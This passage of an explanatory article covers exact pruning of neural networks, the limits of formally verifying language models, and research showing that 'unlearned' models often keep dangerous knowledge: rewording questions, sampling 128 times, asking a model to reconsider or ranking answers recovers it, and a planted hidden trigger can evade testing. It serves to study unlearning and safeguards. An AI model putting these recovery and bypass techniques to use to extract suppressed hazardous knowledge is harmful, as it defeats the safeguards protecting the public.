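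Even complete removal guarantees only that particular instructions are gone. Others may do the same job, as with the interpreter's sorting function. Bilal and colleagues' annotators could cut only 8 per cent of the text editor sed when they had to keep its option for running scripts, because a user's script might use almost any of its features. Attackers can also rebuild missing behaviour from gadgets, which the program's developers never meant anyone to use separately.

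## Deleting neurons proved inactive in small networks, and where the proof stops

Researchers have trimmed small neural networks the way a compiler trims a program, deleting a part only after proving that no permitted input uses it. *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam, 2019) set out the idea, and *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) tested it on networks that read handwritten digits. The aim was to save memory and computing time. Serra and his co-authors later called the approach exact compression. It leaves all of the network's answers unchanged, while most methods for shrinking a network delete whatever seems to matter least and accept some change in the answers.

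### A neuron that never switches on

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number called its bias. A ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit) passes the total on if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0, so it works rather like an `if` statement. Here is one with two inputs, a and b:

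$$\max(0,\; 0.5a + 0.3b - 1)$$

Suppose a and b are the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The total is highest when both are 1, when it equals 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.2. The neuron therefore outputs 0 for every permitted input, which makes it stably inactive. The next layer multiplies that 0 by a weight and adds the result, which is also 0, so deleting the neuron doesn't change the network's output.

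The proof depends on the range of the inputs. If a and b can go up to 2, the total can reach 0.6 and the neuron switches on. Serra and his co-authors therefore define equivalence over an input domain $D$, the set of inputs that count as valid. Two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equivalent over $D$ if

$$f_1(x) = f_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Outside $D$ they may differ. Similarly, the compiler's proof about HOLIDAY_SALE held only while the flag stayed fixed at 0. Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller domain allows more deletions, because fewer inputs can switch a neuron on.

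The neuron's calculation is unreachable over $D$, but it stays in the file until somebody deletes the neuron. Before then, anyone could make the neuron respond to two bright pixels by changing its bias from −1 to −0.5. Deleting the neuron removes the bias too, so that change is no longer possible.

A neuron whose total never falls below zero is also stable. Its `if` always takes the same branch, so it only does ordinary arithmetic, which can sometimes be moved into neighbouring neurons. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) give an example of a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and five ReLU neurons. One neuron is always off and three are always on. The first output originally combined all five, but it simplifies to $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ minus the output of the remaining neuron, which can be on or off.

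### Finding a neuron's highest possible input

For a neuron in the first layer, the highest total is easy to find. Set each input with a positive weight to its maximum and each input with a negative weight to its minimum. Deeper neurons are harder, because their inputs depend on one another. Consider a network with a single input x between 0 and 1, whose first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x) = x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 1 - x) = 1 - x.$$

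A neuron in the second layer then computes $\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$. This neuron is dead, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ always add up to exactly 1, so $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$ is always −0.5. The analysis that takes the least computation can't prove this. It uses interval bounds, which record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds allow $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$ to reach 0.5, which would switch the neuron on, and the neuron has to be kept. An analysis that recorded only whether numbers were odd or even failed on x(x+1) in the same way.

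Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, compared them with a method that tracks how neurons depend on the original input. Using interval bounds for some of the inner neurons of digit-reading networks moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in one network and by more than 700 in a deeper one. The bounds were still sound, meaning the true values lay inside them, but bounds that wide prove very little.

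Serra and his co-authors use mixed-integer programming instead. A mixed-integer program finds the highest value of some quantity under a list of linear equations and inequalities, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. For each earlier neuron, let $g$ be the total before the ReLU and $h$ the output. The program adds a switch $z$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and a helper variable $s$:

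$$g = h - s, \qquad 0 \le h \le Hz, \qquad 0 \le s \le S(1 - z), \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

$H$ and $S$ are constants large enough not to exclude any value that can occur. If $z$ is 1, then $s$ must be 0, so $h$ equals $g$ and neither is negative. If $z$ is 0, then $h$ must be 0 and $g$ cannot be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver looks for the input in $D$ that gives the chosen neuron its highest total:

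$$G = \max_{x \in D} \,(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ its bias. If $G$ is zero or less, the neuron is stably inactive. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ must come from the same $x$, so the solver finds $G = -0.5$.

Each combination of switch settings is like a path through a program, and both can be infeasible. A network with n ReLU neurons has $2^n$ combinations, so the solver tries to rule out many at once. It first lets the switches take fractional values such as 0.4. This makes the problem much easier, and the answer is never lower than the true maximum. If that answer is below zero, the neuron is dead and the search ends. Otherwise the solver fixes one switch at 0, then at 1, and treats each case as a smaller problem. It can also stop as soon as it finds an input that switches the neuron on.

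### How much the proofs removed

The networks in the 2020 experiments had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 25, 50 or 100 neurons each. They classified digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. In the 93 networks that Serra and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the method found nothing to delete.

Deletions became possible when training included ℓ1 regularisation, a common penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty can shrink a neuron's weights until they are far smaller than its bias. If the bias is negative, no valid image can then bring the neuron's total input above zero. In the largest networks, a light penalty made about 30 of the 200 hidden neurons removable. These networks were also slightly more accurate than those trained without a penalty, at 98.14 against 98.00 per cent.

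*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to networks with up to five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the new algorithm was a median of 183 times faster than the old one. On MNIST, it could remove about 20 per cent of the neurons and 40 per cent of the connections from sufficiently large networks that were as accurate as unpenalised ones. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the runs that finished.

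| Hidden layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | none | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 100 | 0.00005 | 53.6% | 31% | 56% |
| 2 of 100 | 0.0004 | 46.3% | 56% | 81% |
| 5 of 100 | none | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 100 | 0.00005 | 54.0% | 13% | 16% |
| 2 of 800 | none | 60.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 800 | 0.00005 | 58.3% | 23% | 50% |

The differences in accuracy come from the penalty during training, since the deletions change no answer on any valid image. Serra and colleagues say the 56 per cent reduction doesn't worsen accuracy, though those networks scored on average 0.7 points below the unpenalised ones. The five-layer networks are a clearer success, because the penalty made them both more accurate and easier to shrink.

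The proofs for the networks with two layers of 100 neurons took about 13 seconds each. Proofs for some five-layer networks took much longer, and at one setting of the penalty, four of five runs hit the three-hour limit.

Serra and colleagues also compared their deletions with a popular shortcut, which removes the connections with the smallest weights first. Some connections they had proved useless had such large weights that the shortcut would have removed them only after deleting about 99 per cent of the network. So a large weight doesn't mean that a connection does anything.

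### Tests for the live neurons, a proof for the rest

The 2021 algorithm owes much of its speed to an asymmetry between proving and disproving. To show that a neuron is not stable, two inputs are enough, one that switches it on and one that leaves it off. To show that it is stable, the algorithm has to account for every valid input. Serra and colleagues therefore use tests to clear away as many neurons as possible before they attempt a proof:

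1. Run all the training images through the network and list the neurons that never switched on, and those that never switched off.
2. Ask the solver for a valid input that contradicts the list for as many neurons as possible.
3. Cross those neurons off and search again.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no valid input contradicts the list for any neuron still on it.

Any neuron removed from the list of inactive neurons in the third step is activated by some valid input, though by no training image. Deleting it after the first step would have been the same kind of mistake as CHISEL's removal of a check in grep that no test had triggered.

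Serra and colleagues also tried stopping after the first step for networks too large for the solver. On the training images alone, about 32 per cent of neurons in the MNIST networks and 41 per cent in the CIFAR-10 networks looked stable, meaning always on or always off. When they ran the separate test images, 1.16 per cent of the neurons judged stable for MNIST and 0.60 per cent for CIFAR-10 turned out not to be. These low error rates are only minimums, because test images look much like training images and make up a tiny part of the valid inputs. In another type of image network, deleting the neurons wrongly judged stable made no difference to accuracy in most of the settings they tried. That may be good enough for someone who only wants a smaller image classifier, but it would be poor evidence about inputs chosen by an attacker.

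The valid inputs for MNIST include every image whose pixels have brightness from 0 to 1, even random static and completely white squares. A neuron that responds only to static therefore counts as active, even if nobody will ever send the network static. Serra and colleagues tried excluding images much darker or brighter overall than real digits, and the solver finished sooner in about 70 per cent of cases, but the proof then doesn't cover the excluded images.

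### Trying the same proof on a language model

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a language model can no longer play the Sicilian Defence. Exact compression won't do it, since it leaves the model playing exactly as before. The developer has to change the model's behaviour and then prove something about what the changed model can output. This is a problem in neural network verification, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin define as deciding whether a property $\psi$ holds for every input in a set $X$:

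$$\forall x \in X: \; \psi(f(x))$$

The compiler could concentrate on the test that led to the discount line. An ordinary language model has no such test for chess. It uses nearly all its weights in every answer, and what it knows about an opening is probably spread over many neurons that also serve other subjects. Some models send each token through only part of the network, but that part isn't reserved for one subject unless the developers built it to be removable. The proof therefore has to cover nearly the whole model.

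GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and most later models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU. GPT-2's function, GELU, turns a total of −1 into about −0.16 and a total of −3 into about −0.004. For large negative totals, its output gets very close to zero but, in exact arithmetic, doesn't reach it. Deleting a neuron whose output always stays near −0.004 would therefore change the network's output slightly. The verifier would have to prove how much the later layers can magnify that change, and could show approximate equivalence at best.

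Language models also contain many attention heads, units that each set how much every token draws on the others. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that finding a single head's worst possible output is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the numbers representing the tokens can vary freely within fixed ranges. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from multiplying two varying quantities, one from the token being updated and one from the token it draws on. If the developer instead supplies a list of possible tokens for each position, the worst case for a single head becomes easy to compute exactly. But only heads in the first layer read the tokens directly, while later heads read mixtures that earlier layers have made from the whole prompt.

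Even for ReLU networks without attention, deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, and they argue that smooth functions make the problem at least as hard. Zhong and colleagues prove that even checking whether one ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and the solver often finishes quickly on small networks. But the largest networks in the 2021 experiments had 1,600 hidden neurons, while GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 GELU neurons and computes all of them again for every token.

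A verifier can save time by computing bounds on the maximum instead of its exact value. Zhong and colleagues use sound but imperfect bounds to find stable neurons. For the input regions in their experiments, this reduced the number of ReLU neurons by a factor of 10.6 on average. Like a compiler, the method keeps whatever it can't prove safe to remove. In a model with dozens of layers, though, it may be unable to prove anything useful. Memory is also a constraint. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's examples, a single very wide layer takes about four gigabytes before the verifier stores any intermediate results.

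### How many prompts there are

Many current models distinguish around 128,000 tokens. The number of prompts exactly 100 tokens long is then

$$128{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{511}.$$

A 100-token prompt is short, roughly a paragraph. A machine that had tested a billion billion such prompts every second since the universe began would have tested fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

The number of possible prompts doesn't by itself rule out a proof. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each can take 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images, many more than there are 100-token prompts. Like a compiler, the solver can prove things about all of them without trying each one. A language model's size and structure make such proofs impractical. Without a proof, the developer has to test prompts, and there are far too many to try them all.

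Tokens also come from a fixed set, with nothing in between. A verifier can cover them all by drawing a box around the lists of numbers that represent them, but the box also contains points that match no token. If the worst case is one of those points, the verifier has found a counterexample that nobody can type as a prompt, and it still can't determine whether a real one exists.

This question is decidable despite Rice's theorem, because a model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length and calculates its prediction for each in a limited number of steps. A computer could in principle check every prompt, but this would take too long in practice. Testing fewer prompts is not always enough, because researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test of its answers will find.

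### No formula for "can play chess"

Even with unlimited time, a verifier needs a precise statement of the property to check. A neuron's inactivity can be written as one inequality, $G \le 0$, but nobody has written down a comparable formula for a model having a capability.

Chess should be one of the easier cases, because a program can check whether a move is legal and whether it belongs to a known opening. The developer could ask for a proof that the model, given a game in standard notation, never continues with the Sicilian. That proof would not cover a user who describes the position in French, or who asks for a poem whose first letters spell out the move. A wider rule could forbid every reply that mentions c5, the square to which Black moves a pawn in the Sicilian, but it would also stop the model from discussing cell C5 in a spreadsheet.

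Strictly speaking, no reply is unreachable if the software picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Even a model that has never seen a chess game has some chance of producing a perfect account of the Sicilian. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold, for example that no prompt makes a correct continuation more likely than it would be from a model that never learned the opening. That threshold again requires a baseline, this time for a claim about prompts.

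In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) handle the missing definition by having the user supply an "oracle", a fixed procedure that reads a finished reply and accepts or rejects it. The oracle can be a simple text search or another trained model. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any guarantee is relative to the oracle and doesn't cover harmful replies that the oracle accepts. They also note that no procedure can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Judging replies can therefore be undecidable even though the model itself is finite.

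### What researchers have proved about language models

The general methods are still far from handling whole language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two of the main approaches, logical solvers and abstract interpretation (a kind of sound analysis that compilers use), so far work only on small networks. It says progress in abstract interpretation should make it possible to prove individual properties of models with billions of weights.

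Ataei computed guaranteed bounds for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but for one head at a time. Each bound limits how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when its inputs change slightly. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from two standard methods. Combining them into a guarantee about the model's final answer would also require tracking every change through the other heads and layers.

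Fixing the prompt makes it possible to prove things about much larger models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks formal properties of a restricted version of a model's text generation. BEAVER handles models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For a given prompt, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the oracle accepts the reply. It can work from the model's next-token probabilities alone, so smooth neurons and attention cause no difficulty.

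Given a prompt that asks for a customer's private email address, BEAVER starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of an acceptable reply. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token, then repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished reply by one token. Suppose it finds a complete refusal with probability 0.5, which the oracle accepts, and a complete reply that reveals the address with probability 0.2, which the oracle rejects. The remaining 0.3 belongs to replies it hasn't finished exploring, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.5 and 0.8. If the user requires at least 0.9, this already proves that the prompt is risky. BEAVER can stop at any point and its current bounds will be correct.

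Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a method based on sampling replies did. BEAVER can also prove that a prompt is safe, which sampling a few harmless replies cannot do.

Such a proof covers every reply to one prompt, but showing that a capability is unreachable requires a proof for every prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection. In one experiment they wrapped requests in hostile instructions and concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of these contexts were risky for every model and task. That estimate applies only to the collection they sampled from, and an attacker can write a prompt outside it.

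## Unlearned models tested with questions

Nobody can yet prove how a full-size language model will respond to every prompt, so researchers who make a model unlearn something check the result by questioning it. What its answers are worth depends partly on how the unlearning worked. Most methods are a form of fine-tuning. They define a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible, with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set:

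$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set $F$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

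Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the reply $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over $F$. A logarithm has no lowest value. Cutting a sentence's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, and a further cut to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of sentences just as strongly, even when the model would already almost never produce them. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent without a retain term and found that the model soon lost its general usefulness and produced gibberish.

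Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the new probability with the one the original model gave, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its push on a sentence weakens as the sentence's probability falls. With $\beta$ set to 1, a sentence at a tenth of its original probability gets 18 per cent of the push it would get under gradient ascent, and one at a hundredth gets 2 per cent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

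Both methods can use the same retain terms, such as the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or a penalty for moving away from the model's original predictions there. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget half of a dataset about invented authors, NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results. Earlier methods had struggled with a tenth of it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model, on the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose one layer and trained the model to minimise

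$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's output for the text $x$, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's output at that layer, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets its length. When the model reads text like the forget set, the later layers receive something close to a fixed, meaningless list of numbers. On the retain set $R$ they receive roughly what they did before. An earlier version, CUT, used a direction with a meaning. It took the difference between the layer's outputs for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject.

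None of these losses directly measures the distance to a model that never saw the forget set. That model would minimise only the loss on the retain set, while gradient-ascent methods also reward bad predictions on the forget set, which can make a model worse on that set than one that never saw it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, made small networks forget a class of handwritten digits and stopped each method when its forget loss matched that of a retrained network. The networks' outputs still differed from one another and from the retrained network's, so a developer who reaches the intended loss still has to test how the model behaves.

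### Why 25 per cent looked like success

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or is closely related to it, so that the test would be safe to publish.

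Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses will get about 25 per cent right. Before unlearning, the open-weight model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5 per cent on the biology questions. After CUT it scored 29.3 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, only fell from 58.5 to 57.0. This looks like a clean removal: the dangerous subject is down to guesswork and everything else is nearly intact. (Not quite everything, because scores on the MMLU sections on virology and computer security dropped sharply.)

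Li and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could get the knowledge back. They ran an automated search for wording that would make Yi-34B, a larger model, answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after CUT the model was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only two questions and one kind of attack.

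Researchers still use WMDP in this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions and compares its method with NPO and RMU.

However, a model can score 25 per cent for reasons other than ignorance. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested an NPO model that scored 26 per cent on the biology questions. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. When they removed the options and let the model write freely, it produced gibberish. A model in that state would score about 25 per cent regardless of what knowledge remained in its weights.

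A score of 25 per cent is also not obviously the right target. A model that had learned ordinary biology but had never read a paper on dangerous viruses could probably rule out some wrong options and score above chance. If the aim is to match such a model, a score of 25 per cent may mean that the unlearning removed too much knowledge.

### Two invented authors

Invented facts make the baseline easier to control. The TOFU dataset contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each, so a model can learn about them only from the dataset. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors, then used six methods to make it forget two, ten or twenty of them. Microsoft Research presented the study to a wider audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30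 November 2026.

Two of the methods add something to the prompt instead of changing the weights, and they did badly when there were more authors to forget. The other four change the weights: NPO, RMU, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers.

The standard score here is forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 at all three sizes. These scores are p-values from a statistical test for a difference between the two models, not percentages forgotten. A high value means that the test found no sign of a difference. Two authors have only 40 questions between them, and with so few the test can miss a fairly large difference.

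Gupta and colleagues then varied the questions about those two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, changing its wording, its setting or the form of answer required, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Replies that leaked |
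|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The three methods with excellent forget quality leaked in 73 to 75 per cent of replies. The highest figure in the paper's abstract, 84.3 per cent, was for RMU, whose forget quality was much lower. Questions translated into seven other languages produced leaks in only about 3 per cent of replies, but Gupta and colleagues measured those leaks differently and warn against comparing the two figures directly.

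The judge's scores are too unreliable to conclude that three quarters of the facts survived. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. One of these replies said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave it 0.739. Another reply gave the right answer and scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Gupta and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the judge's scores closely follow a count of the words that a reply shares with the correct answer. But apart from the parents' jobs, the reply about the architect and the journalist repeats the correct answer nearly word for word, and Reisizadeh and colleagues had already warned that word counts on TOFU can be high when the crucial detail is missing.

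Some correct answers may also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model answers a reworded question correctly by giving Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but this is easy to guess from his name. The 87.5 per cent in the table comes from the model before unlearning. To know how much of the rest is memory, one would want to put the same eight styles of question to a model that had never read about either author.

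### Asking the same question 128 times

Reisizadeh and colleagues did include that baseline, in a simpler experiment. Most tests have the model pick its likeliest token at every step, so that it always gives the same reply. Deployed services usually pick partly at random, and a user can ask again. If a model gives away a fact in 1 per cent of its replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 128 tries is

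$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$$

The researchers asked a smaller Llama model each TOFU question many times and estimated how often at least one reply contained the right answer.

| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The NPO model got 74.5 per cent of the answers right at least once in 128 guesses. A model that never trained on the forgotten authors still got 62 per cent, presumably because 128 guesses at someone's genre or country often include the right one. NPO's excess over that baseline, about 12 points, is real but much smaller than the 74.5 per cent suggests.

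RULE, Yoon and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples replies from the model being unlearned, adds any leaks to the forget set and trains again. The resulting model leaks far less than the retrained model, which means it avoids correct answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes give by chance. That might satisfy a company that only wants a fact kept quiet, but it doesn't meet the standard Yoon and colleagues propose, which is that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained one.

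### Telling the model to think again

Users also argue with models. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. After each model's first answer, they asked it to reconsider. In a separate run, they told it when its answer was wrong and ruled that option out. With an option ruled out, a model that is only guessing gets 25 per cent right the first time and a third of the remaining 75 per cent the second time, so chance accuracy over both attempts is 50 per cent.

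These are the results for Llama. The gradient ascent and NPO models both had a retain term.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | After ruling out a wrong answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% | 26.8% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% | 55.2% |

Asking the gradient ascent and NPO models to reconsider roughly doubled their scores, even though the request contained no information about biology. The effect was weaker on Zephyr, where the NPO model rose from 25 to 37 per cent and the gradient ascent model from 25 to 33 per cent.

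The gradient ascent and NPO models did little better than chance on MMLU, which is also a four-option test. The unlearning had therefore spoiled their first answers to multiple-choice questions on almost any subject, not just dangerous biology. In Pan and Wang's results, six different unlearned models score exactly 24.67 per cent on the biology questions in at least one setting. That would happen if each of them picked the same letter every time. If so, ruling out that letter would be enough to reveal the knowledge the models still had.

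RMU worked much better. Its scores stayed close to chance in both runs, and it kept nearly all of its general knowledge. But it had drawbacks. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it in only 18 per cent of cases, while the original Llama almost always did. Its MMLU score also fell from 55 to 23 per cent when the conversation already included questions from the forgotten subject, so a student who asked it about viruses and then about history might get useless answers to both.

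Earlier conversation had a smaller effect on the other models. One NPO version of Llama improved from 26 to 33 per cent on the dangerous biology questions after several exchanges about sociology in which it was given the right answer whenever it was wrong.

Pan and Wang also tried stronger unlearning, in which gradient ascent and NPO changed the weights more at each step. The models then revealed less in conversation, but they also stopped revising their answers when told to, and earlier conversation no longer improved their general scores as it had after milder unlearning. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity rather than deeper erasure. Scores on questions can't really show which it is, and examining the insides of such models gives better evidence.

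### What 10,000 failed prompts show

Suppose that an unlearned model does pass. A tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from those that users normally send, and none of them brings the capability out. Let $p$ be the true share of such prompts that would. The chance that all 10,000 fail is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

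$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The tester can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 0.03 per cent of such prompts succeed. On a service that receives 100 million similar prompts a day, that would allow up to about 30,000 successes a day. The true number may well be zero, but this test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one success a day, the tester would need to run about 300 million prompts with no successes.

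Real tests usually support a weaker claim than this. The formula is valid only if the prompts are independent and the tester recognises every success. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 40 questions are far from independent. If an automatic judge misses a third of the successes, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.045 per cent.

The bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. A rare phrase could bring out a capability, just as typing 153 triggered the compiler bug. Attackers can also learn from each failure, as Gupta and colleagues' rewriting model did. Once one attacker finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it, so a prompt that was too rare to appear in any sample may become common within a week.

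If an unlearned model fails every question about the targeted capability, the test shows that the questions did not reach it, just as a test run can leave some code unexecuted. The result also gives an estimate of how rarely ordinary prompts would elicit the capability.

### Why a hosted service might still want it

Unlearning can still be useful to a company whose customers can only send prompts, even without proof that no prompt recovers the capability. If the capability appears only once in several thousand attempts, an attacker needs time to elicit it, and the company can detect the attempts. It can also limit how many prompts an account sends and close accounts that keep probing.

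The answers that questioning does draw out may also be of little use. When Pan and Wang told a model that it was wrong, they already knew the correct answers. Someone who wants dangerous information usually doesn't, and can't easily tell a recovered fact from an invention like the architect and the journalist. But asking the model to reconsider worked even without giving it the correct answers, and some wrong answers are easy to detect by checking other sources.

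Li and colleagues argue for unlearning as a second line of defence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers find ways round the refusals. If the knowledge is gone or badly damaged, getting past a refusal gains them little. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can also apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, just before deployment, so that customers who can only prompt the model cannot simply train the knowledge back in. For researchers with a legitimate need, Li and colleagues suggest keeping an unrestricted version for approved users.

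Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also offer different levels of access, but they share one underlying model, so the difference cannot come from unlearning. An attacker who gets past the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users out of some areas reaches a model that still has the capability. But Anthropic can lift a restriction for some users without training a second model, and it avoids the damage to neighbouring subjects such as virology that Li and colleagues measured.

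## What unlearning changed inside 23 models

A model that fails a question may have lost the answer or may only have stopped giving it. To find out which, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked inside publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the dangerous knowledge without removing it. The figures below for the 23 models come from 新智元's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

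### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

Shone and Dunlap scored the models in two ways on WMDP's 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A harmless question of the same form is "Which port do secure web pages normally use, (A) 22, (B) 80, (C) 443 or (D) 8080?" In the usual test, the model passes if it picks the letter C. The other test drops the letters, and the model passes if it gives "443" a higher probability than each of the other three answers.

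A model can fail the letter test and pass the ranking test. For instance, a model that has learned to reply "A" to every question about computer security might still predict "443" after "secure web pages normally use port".

Some of the 23 models scored close to 25 per cent on letters, but in 14 of them the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The ranking test changes no weights and uses only the model's output probabilities, so anyone who can run one of these 14 models can get it to pick out most of those answers. The knowledge is therefore still present and reachable, though a customer who sees only finished replies would find it harder to reach.

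Some of this may not be memory, since a model that had never read about cybersecurity would also rank some correct answers first.

### A gate, or a block near the output

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers, which the later layers read. A neuron always adds the same fixed list $w$, multiplied by a number $a$ that measures how active the neuron is on the current text:

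$$\text{new list} = \text{old list} + a\,w$$

Shone and Dunlap could therefore examine both what activates a neuron and what it then adds. They compared neurons before and after unlearning and found two main ways the methods lower a model's score.

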